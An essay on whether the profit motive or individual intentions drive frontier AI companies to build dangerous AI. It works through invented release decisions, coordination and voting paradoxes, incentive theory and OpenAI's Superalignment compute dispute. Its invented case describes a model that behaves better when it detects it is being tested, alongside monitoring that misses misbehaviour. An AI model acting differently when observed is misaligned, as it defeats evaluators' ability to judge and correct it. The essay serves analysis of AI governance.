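# Does the profit motive or individual intention drive the development of dangerous AI inside companies?

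## What does it mean to say that profit, or people, drives dangerous AI?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models. The best-known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. Many people inside and outside these companies worry that the companies are building dangerous AI, meaning systems that could cause serious harm through misuse, through accident or because people lose control of them. That harm could range from injury to a single user to catastrophe. People who share this worry disagree about why the companies keep building.

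Some blame the profit motive for dangerous AI, meaning the pressure that revenue, funding, share value and the need to stay solvent put on a company's decisions. That pressure is now very large. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in November 2026, it was valued at $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard (2026). Others blame individual intention, which is what a particular researcher, manager or founder in the company wants and believes.

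Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, says that "for the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits." The quote appears in Rogelberg (2026), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, which Fortune published in March 2026, but it may be older, since Fortune ran a version of the story in August 2025. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, thinks it "really insane that for-profit companies are the ones building this technology". Another former Anthropic employee, Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, instead emphasizes sincere altruistic belief, which feeds the race by making it seem a duty to stay ahead of less trusted rivals. In an Atlantic essay covered by Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, David Robinson, who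 led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026, faults the culture.

These four people are answering somewhat different questions, partly because "profit drives dangerous AI" can mean at least three different things.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that profit drives dangerous AI is a causal claim that, without the pull of money, a company would build something less dangerous, or build the same thing more slowly and carefully. The usual argument for it appeals to externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than those who made the decision, as when a factory's smoke drifts over another town. A company that releases a flawed model collects the revenue, while strangers may bear most of the damage.

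*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents an extreme version of this argument. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so in purely financial terms bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for it. A company that followed only its financial interests would therefore accept a real risk of human extinction in exchange for more revenue. The essay acknowledges that real companies, unlike this idealised one, are also under pressure to do good or follow a stated mission, and it reaches no confident conclusion about how these pressures balance against financial ones.

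The override claim is that researchers want one thing and money makes the company do another. This assumes that the researchers want something different from what makes money. But Hinton told Rogelberg that researchers follow their curiosity and have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images, and that they don't start from the question of humanity's future. If he is right about them, profit can drive the whole enterprise without overriding much that they want.

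Money can also influence decisions by changing what people want. Frontier AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them in stages if they stay. (Coxon left Anthropic before his had fully vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI, where he worked before.) A researcher with a lot of unvested shares may come to sincerely want the next launch. In that case profit has shaped the decision without causing a clash between researcher and company that anyone could observe.

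Staff may instead back a risky step for their own reasons. In the comments on *Irresponsible Companies*, one reader argues that employees often accept such steps because they think their company's bankruptcy would shift power to somebody less responsible. The reader considers this at least as central as cases where staff object but can't stop the step. A commenter who works at OpenAI offers a more mundane explanation, that for most people a job is just a job. These are impressions from a forum thread, without survey data, but they are enough to show that the claim that companies override staff objections needs its own evidence.

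Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complained that the letter was short on specifics. That matters here because, in the lines Landymore quotes, Sharma didn't say that the pressure came from money.

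The last claim, the control claim, is that researchers who object lack the power to change what the company builds. This is not specific to business, because a scientist in a government laboratory or a charity can have just as little say over a project. A scientist in a company can also have no say without minding it.

Distinguishing the claims matters because people tend to use evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, a resignation in protest shows that somebody disagreed with the company and thought leaving was better than staying. That gives some support to the override and control claims, but it is very little evidence about whether the company would have done the same thing with no money at stake.

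### Two tests and an invented release

Two thought experiments help separate the effects of incentives from those of individuals. The first keeps the incentives the same (including the investors, rivals and bills) but puts different people in the jobs. The second keeps the same people but changes what they stand to gain or lose. If the outcome would stay the same in one of these experiments, the factor it changed wasn't necessary to that outcome.

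Here is an invented case for testing these claims. A company is two weeks from releasing a model when a junior researcher finds that the model behaves better whenever it can tell it is being tested. Nobody knows how it will behave with customers, and finding out would take six more weeks. The chief executive, a founder who holds most of the shareholders' votes, releases the model on schedule.

(The case isn't far-fetched. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) relates that testers of OpenAI's model Astra told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The same account credits OpenAI with an expensive pause in its biggest training run, so the real story is messier than the invented one.)

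The following numbers are also invented. Waiting would cost the company $100 million in lost sales and delayed funding. The founder estimates that the flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster and that the disaster would do $50 billion in damage, so the expected harm is $500 million. But the company would be bankrupt after paying the first $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. The other $480 million is an externality. A founder who considered only the company's finances would release, because $20 million is less than the $100 million cost of waiting, while someone who counted everybody's losses equally would wait, because $500 million is more.

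Most people are somewhere in between. Let *k* be the weight that the founder gives to a dollar of harm to outsiders, so that *k* = 0 means ignoring them and *k* = 1 means counting their dollar like the company's own. In millions of dollars, the founder releases the model when

100 > 20 + 480*k*

which is to say when *k* is below one sixth. Suppose that this founder's *k* is 0.1. The right-hand side comes to 68, and the model goes out.

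In the people swap, a new chief executive with a *k* of 0.5 replaces the founder. Waiting still costs $100 million, but the right-hand side is now 260, so the company waits. In the incentive swap, the founder returns, but a patient funder has already covered part of the bills, so waiting costs only $50 million. Since 50 is less than 68, the company waits again, even though the same founder released the model when waiting cost $100 million.

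Both swaps changed the outcome, so the large gain from releasing and the founder's lack of much concern for strangers were both necessary. Arguing over which was the "real" cause is therefore unproductive, though it is reasonable to ask which is easier to change. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also allows for both causes. It warns that perceived competitive pressure makes developers less cautious, and that some operators may use "their own personal calculus" to judge that the economic gain the market offers is worth the risk.

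The swaps can come out in other ways.

| Does the people swap change the outcome? | Does the incentive swap change it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both causes were necessary |
| No | Yes | The incentives would have moved anyone likely to hold the job |
| Yes | No | The person would have done it without the money |
| No | No | Something else did it, or either cause was enough alone |

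If neither removing the profit motive nor replacing the people involved would prevent a dangerous release, the result is hard to interpret. Culture could explain it, if working habits outlast both the people and the funding. So could a race for power or prestige rather than revenue, in which being first matters so much that each competitor is tempted to cut precautions. But the result would be the same if a founder would release the system out of conviction, with or without the money, and the founder's likely replacement would release it for the money alone. Only changing both the people and the profit motive at once would distinguish this case from the other two.

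The row in which only the people matter is stranger than it looks, because the person responsible needn't be callous. Suppose that the founder believes a careless rival would take the lead during the six weeks, and that this would add $600 million to the expected harm to outsiders. The founder now releases when

100 + 600*k* > 20 + 480*k*

A founder who counts strangers fully (*k* = 1) compares 700 for releasing with 500 for waiting, and releases. Without the $100 million, the comparison is 600 to 500, and the founder still releases. A founder with the same belief but a *k* of 0.1 and no money at stake compares 60 with 68 and waits. Given that belief, caring more about strangers makes release more likely. This is roughly Zarkesh's worry, and in such a case the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the founder is right about the rival.

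Anyone can make the people swap come out "yes" by choosing an implausibly virtuous replacement, so the replacement has to be someone the board and investors might really appoint. The incentive swap doesn't fully isolate incentives, because a company that pays less will eventually employ different people. Nobody can run either swap on a real company, but researchers can look for rough approximations, such as experiments that pay some participants to accept a harm, or industries in which public and private operators ran the same dangerous machinery.

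### Whose intention?

In the invented case, the people swap meant replacing the founder. Replacing the junior researcher instead gives a different result. A bolder researcher might have raised the alarm a week earlier, and a timid one might never have written the finding down, in which case the founder would have released the model without knowing about it. These differences matter, but once the founder has the finding, the researcher's wishes have no further direct effect on the decision. A junior researcher's intentions govern what they look for, what they report and whether they stay in the job.

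A founder with voting control holds shares that carry more than half of the votes, so the other owners together can't outvote the founder. The founder's wishes and beliefs then come close to being company policy, although the company may still fail if the founder scares off every investor. So even if a thousand researchers at the company mean well, their intentions may predict very little about what it will release.

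The two explanations also overlap when a founder releases the model to get rich. Both apply, because the release depends on the money on offer and on how much the founder wants it. A less greedy founder would have waited, and so would the same founder with less to gain, so the case belongs in the table's top row. Hinton's remark about owners and short-term profit is ambiguous, since he could be describing how market pressure affects anyone who owns such a company or what its present owners are like.

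The history of AI companies offers a crude people swap, a test of whether different founders would have led to a different outcome. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind (now Google's AI laboratory), points out that its two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. Elon Musk and Sam Altman then planned OpenAI in 2015 as a safer alternative to DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough, and Musk had been talking publicly about his fear of AI for years before he started xAI. All four sets of founders meant to be careful, but they still ended up in a race. This suggests that changing the people doesn't change the outcome, but the test is narrow. By Mallaby's account, these founders were all excited by the technology as well as frightened of it, so the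 test leaves out anyone frightened enough to stay out of the business.

Observers disagree about what the heads of AI companies want. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) that they are scared of what they are about to build and would like something to defuse the race, though they generally don't believe anything can. If he's right, replacing them with other frightened people would change little. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky strongly rejected the idea that everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. On his view, it matters a good deal who is in charge, because some of those now racing don't want to slow down. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, so he has a stake in the answer, but he also sees some of these people more closely than most.

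## How can a company of well-meaning people build what most of them would not choose?

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that a company can risk the end of the world even if every employee would rather it didn't. This challenges an assumption behind asking who is in charge, which is that a company does roughly what the people inside it want. The essay first explains why taking such a risk could make financial sense, and then how a company could take it against its employees' wishes.

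### When bankruptcy is as bad as the end of the world

As explained earlier, a company loses no more money if the world ends than if it goes bankrupt. In the essay's hypothetical example, a company must either accept a 10% chance of destroying the world or lose 20% of its market share for certain. If the company's value is proportional to its market share, the gamble loses 10% of that value on average, compared with 20% for the safe option, so a company that considered only its finances would gamble.

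Suppose a company worth $100 billion must decide whether to release a model now or wait. Releasing it carries a 5% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the company along with much else, but no risk of bankruptcy from losing customers to rivals. Waiting carries a 10% chance of that bankruptcy, but no risk of catastrophe. The company's expected loss is $5 billion if it releases and $10 billion if it waits, so a company that counts only its own survival releases the model. It would do so however large the harm to everyone else, because that harm isn't part of its calculation.

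Now suppose that the catastrophe would also do $10 trillion of damage to outsiders, and that the company counts it. The expected loss from releasing rises to 5% of $10.1 trillion, which is $505 billion, while waiting still costs $10 billion. With the weight *k* that a founder gives to a dollar of harm to outsiders, and with amounts in billions of dollars, the founder releases when

0.05 × (100 + 10,000*k*) < 0.10 × 100

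which is to say when *k* is below 0.01. The founder in the earlier example, whose *k* was only 0.1, would wait here. So would almost anyone who cared about strangers at all.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, even selfish employees should want to wait, because going ahead would mean accepting a 5% chance of dying to avoid a 10% chance of having to find another job. The same goes for shareholders. A company that took this gamble would be serving a financial interest that nobody in it shares, so the argument also needs an explanation of how the gamble could go ahead.

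The law is supposed to make companies count some of the harm they do to others. Hasnas (2019) argues that damages, fines and lost reputation are "more than sufficient" to stop people from forming companies in order to do harm and escape responsibility for it. That is plausible for harms that a company can afford to pay for. But the catastrophe in the example already costs the company everything it has, so the threat of damages adds nothing to its expected loss. (Hasnas was arguing against the criminal punishment of corporations, where the harms are usually much smaller.)

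### Pay and hiring

The simplest way to get people to do something they don't want to do is to pay them. *Irresponsible Companies* suggests that an AI company could overcome its employees' reluctance to gamble with the world by paying them very well, and could offer those who still hesitated "the chance to shape the future of the universe". The essay relies little on this explanation because taking the money would be morally questionable, and its claim is about companies full of good people.

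The OpenAI employee who commented on the essay also doubts that money explains much about senior colleagues. The employee thinks quite a few of them now care more about achieving something great in machine learning or being part of something important, and guesses that very capable people who mainly want money leave after a few years to retire or start their own companies. This only partly contradicts the essay, which lists a chance to shape the future as one of the inducements. It suggests that cutting pay might change less than one would expect.

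Hiring can have more effect than pay, because it can produce a workforce that doesn't need persuading. Suppose ten equally skilled candidates estimate the chance of catastrophe in the invented example at 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 11.5%. Their average is 5%, which is the true figure. If the company ends up employing the three least worried candidates, its staff will put the risk at about 1.2% on average. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, and all three sincerely believe the release is much safer than it is. This is a selection effect, a change in a group's average views that comes only from who joins, stays and leaves. A company could also select for shyness, and its worried employees would then rarely speak up.

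The OpenAI employee calls selective hiring "very real", but says candidates and staff do much of the selecting themselves. Many people who worry about extinction from AI refuse to join OpenAI, and people who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. The employee also thinks the vast majority of those who remain don't take that risk seriously. If so, the essay's imagined company, in which everyone would prefer caution, doesn't describe OpenAI very well, because OpenAI would have few objections to override.

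Another commenter replied that OpenAI didn't start out this way. This commenter argued that OpenAI has in effect filtered out people with strong views on safety if the signals it sends keep them away and those already there feel sidelined. The employee points instead to growth. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year the employee had worked there, and people arriving from Google or Amazon brought those companies' cultures with them. These explanations are compatible, and money plays some part in both, since doubling staff every year takes a lot of funding.

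Incentives can lead a company to build dangerous AI without anyone plotting to do so. *Unconscious Economics*, an essay that *Irresponsible Companies* cites, distinguishes three ways in which incentives change behaviour. People may respond to them deliberately, as when video makers who are paid per view write misleading titles to get clicks. Rewards may also reinforce a habit without anyone noticing, or affect who stays in the business. The essay suggests that the last two probably matter more than deliberate responses.

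A manager at an AI company who gets praise for launching on time might slowly become quicker to approve launches, without ever deciding to care less about testing. A colleague who keeps asking for delays might get a smaller team each year and eventually leave. The remaining managers would then favour launching, though none had knowingly put revenue ahead of safety. *Irresponsible Companies* predicts that most of the mechanisms it describes will arise this way. Companies compete, and those that survive will tend to have practices that help them earn money, whatever their founders intended.

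An explanation that needs no plot is hard to refute. One participant in the discussion warned that anyone who looks for selective hiring and finds nothing can always suppose that it works even more indirectly. Another suggested measuring, for example, how many employees who voiced a serious disagreement were still on the same team two years later. Nobody in the discussion had such figures, so the best evidence there for selective hiring is one employee's impression of one company.

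### Why people who disagree go along

Selection is never complete, so some employees will still think a release is a mistake. *Irresponsible Companies* argues that they may go along with it because each of them expects the others to.

Suppose that ten engineers have to finish a release, and that the company can replace up to three of them without missing its date. If four or more refuse, the release stops, and the company can't afford to punish any of them. Stopping the release is worth 10 points to one of these engineers, and losing her job would cost her 3. Her results depend on what her nine colleagues do:

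| | Two or fewer colleagues refuse | Exactly three refuse | Four or more refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| She complies | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| She refuses | −3 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that at most two colleagues will refuse and a 5% chance that exactly three will. Refusing then changes her expected result by 0.9 × (−3) + 0.05 × 10 = −2.2, so she complies. If all ten engineers reason like this, the release goes ahead and each gets 0. If they had all refused, each would have got 10 and none would have gained by backing out. This is a coordination problem, in which a group can get stuck with a result all its members dislike because of what they expect of one another.

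The problem is worse if many outsiders are willing to take the engineers' jobs. But a company that fires people loses time and has to settle for less skilled replacements, so the essay advises people not to comply with things they oppose.

The OpenAI employee disputes how large a role firing plays. This person knows of only one arguable case of OpenAI firing somebody for acting on a belief about extinction risk, and its circumstances were complicated. By this account, worried people mostly feel sidelined or unhappy and choose to leave. This corrects the essay, but the coordination problem remains. If the engineer lost only 1 point by refusing, because she kept her job but lost influence, her expected result would still fall by 0.4. She would refuse if she lost nothing by it, so protection from retaliation could matter, but it would have to cover being ignored as well as being fired.

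Employees can also try to change what their colleagues expect. Fortune (2026) reported in September that AI company employees were "breaking ranks" and asking former colleagues to consider whether to keep working on a technology that could cause catastrophe. Such an appeal may help even if the engineers learn nothing new about AI from it, because it gives each of them some reason to think that others might refuse too. Companies face a similar problem with their rivals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said he worries about racing to build AI that improves itself, and Fortune reports that he favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might cover every company.

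### What employees know, and what they think of their rivals

Employees can't object to a risk they don't know about. In the essay's example, a person can see the risk only if they know three separate facts, each from a different team's work.

Suppose one team finds that a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. A second team learns that a large customer plans to leave the model running unsupervised for days, and a third finds that the monitoring software misses most misbehaviour. Each fact may look manageable on its own, but an employee who knew all three might be alarmed. If the teams don't talk to one another, there may be nobody who knows all three. A company could also have a team that understands the whole risk but is too isolated or underfunded to influence anyone.

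The OpenAI employee doubts that this kind of compartmentalisation has mattered much so far, or that it often determines whether someone worries about extinction. The employee says that teams in a large company don't talk to each other by default, and that even when they do, changing course often takes a lot of work from people higher up. So even if better communication made everyone aware of the problem, the release might still go ahead.

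The forum reader mentioned earlier argued that other employees know about the risk and support taking it to keep their company alive. According to that reader, a surviving company could, for example, lobby for good policies, or show others that some safety work is cheap by doing work its replacement wouldn't bother with.

In the invented example, releasing carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, while waiting carries a 10% chance of bankruptcy, which would hand the company's position to a more careless rival. For waiting to be more dangerous, bankruptcy would have to raise the chance of catastrophe by more than 50 percentage points (10% of 50% is 5%), which is a very strong claim about a rival. But the three unworried employees from the hiring example put the risk of releasing at only about 1.2%, so they need to believe only that bankruptcy would add more than 12 points. Selective hiring can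 therefore make the argument from survival look much stronger to a company's staff than it should.

The commenter thinks the reasoning is sensible if the company really will use its power well, but worries that people at so many companies believe this about their own. Employees of OpenAI or of Anthropic may be right that their company is the more careful of the two, but both groups can't be right.

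### The problem of many hands

Suppose the release goes ahead and ends in disaster. An evaluator noticed the problem but didn't press the point. A manager cut the evaluator's warning to one line, a lawyer checked only the contracts, and the chief executive relied on the manager's summary. All of them contributed, and it is hard to say who is responsible.

The political theorist Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, in which so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The problem also bears on why such decisions get made, because people who don't expect to be responsible for a result may try less hard to prevent it. (Researchers have tested this in experiments on shared responsibility.)

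People in this position often say that somebody else would have done the same thing. The OpenAI employee reports that colleagues "absolutely do" argue this way about themselves and about OpenAI. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if the excuse works for one person, it works for every possible replacement too, and then no one is responsible. He would still count an action as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it when nobody else was ready to do the same.

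Thompson is also sceptical of executives who say they had no choice. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must either throw his cargo overboard or let the ship sink. The captain didn't choose those options, but he is still responsible for picking one. By the same reasoning, a founder who can't get out of a race between companies may still decide how much to spend on testing. Executives also can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't know about a particular mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Thompson's example is a workplace with strong incentives to finish a job as fast as possible. An executive who ties bonuses to a launch date is partly responsible for the tests employees skip, even without knowing which ones.

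Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, go further and call it "too quick" to conclude from such cases that individual responsibility falls short. Thompson thinks it does fall short, because the damage from a large disaster can exceed what the individuals involved could reasonably answer for, even with all their faults added together. He proposes also holding people responsible for the organisation's design. Specific people would be assigned to find and correct structural flaws, so that it would be clear whom to blame if they didn't. They would need to be independent of the organisation and also know it well, which is difficult because much of that knowledge comes from working there for years and making friends.

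Thompson's proposal matters for the dispute over profit and intention because people decide how a company pays its staff and who sees a warning. Market pressure may push those decisions in one direction, but anyone who knows they are dangerous and has the power to change them shares responsibility for the result.

### A decision that every member rejects

A group can also reach a decision that all its members oppose when everyone is well informed and votes honestly. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of a company whose employees own it. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Three employees judge these matters as follows:

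| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee thinks a different condition fails, so each opposes giving up the pay rise. But each condition passes by two votes to one. If the group votes on the conditions and follows the results, it buys a device that none of its members wanted to pay for.

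Three managers might agree to release an AI model only if it is secure, the monitoring works and the company can respond to an emergency. If each manager doubts a different condition, all three would vote against the release. But if the company holds a separate majority vote on each condition, every condition passes two to one and the company releases the model.

Changing the voting rule doesn't fully solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can do all of the following at once: accept any combination of individually rational opinions, give every member equal weight, treat every question in the same way, always settle every question without contradiction, and accept whatever follows from the judgements it has accepted.

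A group can avoid contradictions by giving up one of these requirements. For example, it can stop insisting on an answer to every question and require more than a bare majority. With four connected questions, as in these examples, a threshold of more than three quarters is enough to prevent contradictions. For three managers that means unanimity, so none of the conditions for release would pass, while everyone would support the decision not to release. However, a group with such a rule will often fail to decide anything.

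The voting problem can lead a group towards either caution or danger, depending on how the group frames the choice. In the original example, the employees get a safety device they didn't want, and in the other, the managers get a release they didn't want. A company that releases a model once every item on a checklist has majority support can end up releasing too much. A company that delays only when every item on a list of reasons for delay has majority support can end up delaying against its members' wishes. Pressure for revenue could influence which list a company writes, but so could a founder's beliefs or habits that staff brought from their last employer.

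Most companies escape the problem another way, by giving some people more say than others. List and Pettit observe that corporate bodies implicitly authorize directors to keep the group's decisions consistent, whatever the members' views, though shareholders can still revolt. A chief executive who decides alone on a release won't run into the voting paradox, but the three managers' doubts will affect the decision only if the chief executive listens to them.

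## Who decides what an AI researcher works on?

A chief executive can ignore a researcher's doubts about a release, but many doubts never reach one. To show that a model is dangerous, a researcher needs time, computers and access to the model, all of which other people in the company control.

Suppose the junior researcher in the invented case, who found that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, now wants to build a test that the model can't recognise. She can come up with the idea on her own, but she needs a lot of permission to act on it.

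### From an idea to a release

Arrangements differ between companies, but a project like hers usually goes through these steps:

| Step | Who usually decides | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a team | Executives set the team's size, and its leader picks the members | Choose an employer, or ask for a transfer |
| Getting computing power | Executives | Apply, and look for a senior ally |
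| Getting access to the model | Executives and security staff | Ask, or make do with an older model |
| Publishing the results | Managers and internal reviewers | Write the paper and argue with the reviewers |
| Launching the product | The chief executive or other senior managers | Report what she found |

An AI researcher has the most influence over her work before she takes the job. If several companies want her, she can insist on a particular team or manager. But her contract probably won't guarantee her a research topic, and the company can move her later.

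Next she needs computing power. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" and for access to technology, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said those who didn't work on language models often got nothing, or too little to find out whether their ideas worked. Even the teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators felt neglected, so safety research isn't the only work that loses out.

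Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still got most of the company's computing power and investment, and that it included hundreds of projects started by researchers rather than executives. Both accounts could be true, because a company can spend most of its computing power on long-term research and still refuse most people who want to leave its main line of work.

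Seniority doesn't guarantee computing power either. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI vice-president, wanted to study models that keep learning from new data. People close to him told the newspaper that the leadership had rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, and he left in January 2026. People familiar with the dispute said that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of model was more promising. If that was why the requests were rejected, the case shows how little control even a senior researcher can have over what he works on, but it doesn't show that money overrode anyone's scientific judgement.

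The researcher in the example also needs a newer model, because an older one may not recognise tests at all, leaving her nothing to study. If she gets everything she asks for and the test works, she can report the result to the founder, who may release the model anyway. She could then protest or resign. Employees can sometimes force an executive to retreat, as Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

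### Why the owner of the computers has the last word

A theory by the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore helps explain this arrangement. Grossman and Hart published its foundations in 1986, and Hart and Moore extended it to employees in 1990. The theory starts from the fact that nobody can write a contract that covers every situation. A researcher's contract might specify a salary for "research on language models" without settling which questions she will study or how many computers she will get.

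On this theory, whoever owns the assets involved has the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, which is called residual control. At an AI company the main assets are the computers, the code and the model weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training and needs in order to work. The company owns the code and weights, and it owns or rents the computers, so its board and executives decide whatever the researcher's contract doesn't cover.

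A company's residual control over its computers works mainly through the power to exclude people from using them. The company can't force a researcher to work on a product she dislikes, but it can stop her from using its computers for anything else. If her future pay depends on access to them, she has a reason to do what the company wants even without being told to.

A researcher who leaves a company probably won't find the same equipment at a university. Chesterman and Loy (2026) point out in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the data, computing power and talent that leading AI research now needs are mostly in private companies. Leaving therefore usually means working under another company's control.

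Ownership can also influence which skills people acquire. Suppose the researcher could spend a year learning how her company's models recognise tests. The knowledge would be worth $1 million, but it would be useless without access to those models. She would have to give up other opportunities worth $600,000. Nobody can describe the discovery in advance, so the company can't credibly promise a price for it, and they will have to bargain afterwards. If they split the million evenly, she would get $500,000 and end up $100,000 worse off. She therefore doesn't start, even though the work would be worth $400,000 more than it cost.

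If she owned the models, she could keep the whole million and would do the work. As an employee, she is better off learning something that any AI company would pay for. This incentive affects commercial skills as well as safety skills, but it is a particular problem for safety work that requires long study of one company's unreleased models.

Residual control is limited because a company doesn't own what its researchers know, so a researcher who is hard to replace can bargain for better terms. The profit motive can affect how owners use their control, but replacing the owners with a government wouldn't give that control to the researchers.

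### The promise of a fifth of the computers

An owner can give up some residual control by promising resources in advance. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

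Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to that share. Executives gave it a much smaller amount in the ordinary budget, which they reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" computing power between reviews, but the sources said executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

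The promise was also vague. One source said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. It was also unclear whether the promise was to one team, because in the same announcement OpenAI called the team its main bet but said it expected many teams to help solve the problem.

These details affect how badly OpenAI broke its promise. The team received around 1% to 2% of the computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised in 2026. That is well short if the team was due 5% in its first year. On the reading most generous to OpenAI, most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, and 1% or 2% would have been on schedule. But the team didn't last a year, so it could not have received the rest.

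The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting computing power started. In November 2023, Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the team had more trouble getting computing power after this, and some said it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. If so, one person's standing mattered, since the company's need for revenue hadn't suddenly changed. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

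Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members of their team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cited a report that the company would fold the team's work into its broader research.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and replied that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. By Kahn's account, they wanted to focus more on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. This is a real disagreement about which research is useful, and executives could hold that view for reasons unrelated to revenue, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%.

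### Rewards for work that managers can measure

Executives can also steer researchers without refusing them anything. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a job with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The employer can't see how much effort the worker puts into each task, but can pay a bonus based on an imperfect measure of the results. Workers dislike pay that depends on luck, so the employer has to compensate them for the risk of a bonus tied to a badly measured task. This makes the bonus expensive, and the employer will offer a small one or none.

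When two tasks compete for the same hours, a bonus for the measured one draws effort away from the other. In one of Holmström and Milgrom's examples, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

In a simplified version, an engineer divides a 40-hour week between shipping (releasing a product to customers) and safety checks. She finds both worthwhile, but each gets more tedious the longer she does it. Her satisfaction from the *h*th hour of either task is worth 100 − 3*h* dollars to her. Without a bonus, she spends 20 hours on each.

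Now her manager adds a bonus of *b* dollars for each hour's worth of shipping. If she spends *s* hours on checks, she will adjust her week until another hour of either task is worth the same to her:

100 − 3*s* = 100 − 3(40 − *s*) + *b*

This gives *s* = 20 − *b*/6. A bonus of $60 cuts her safety checks from 20 hours to 10, and a bonus of $120 cuts them to zero. She cares about safety as much as before, and nobody has told her to skip a check.

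A bonus like this can also hurt the company. Suppose each hour she spends shipping earns the company $300, and each hour she spends on checks saves it $500 in repairs and lost customers. If she moves ten hours from checks to shipping, the company gains $3,000 and loses $5,000. A company that wanted only profit would then be better off paying her a flat salary.

But suppose outsiders get $300 of the $500 benefit from each hour of checks. Skipping ten hours then costs the company only $2,000, so it comes out $1,000 ahead, minus whatever the bonus adds to her total pay. Bad measurement can make any employer neglect safety by mistake, including a charity that rewards its scientists for the number of papers they publish. But when the harm falls on outsiders, a profit-seeking company has less reason to correct the mistake.

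One possible remedy, based on Holmström and Milgrom's model, is to put hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs without strong bonuses. Creating a dedicated safety team does roughly this. Its members don't have to choose between doing a safety check and earning a bonus, but they still need the company to give them computing power, as the Superalignment team found.

### What product managers report

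In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied whether rewards at work favour shipping. They asked product managers, who coordinate the engineers, designers and others working on a product, about their use of generative AI. They interviewed 25 in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries, about half of them product managers.

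One interviewee, whom the researchers call Jae, complained that they couldn't get promoted without shipping a product, and said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". The researchers concluded that rewards weren't meaningfully aligned with responsibility for ethics. That conclusion fits Holmström and Milgrom's model, but it doesn't mean that ethical work earns nothing, and the remark about promotion comes from one person.

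In the survey, 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using AI responsibly, while 77% said it was unclear what responsible use meant. Paying people more to be responsible won't help much if they don't know what responsible use means.

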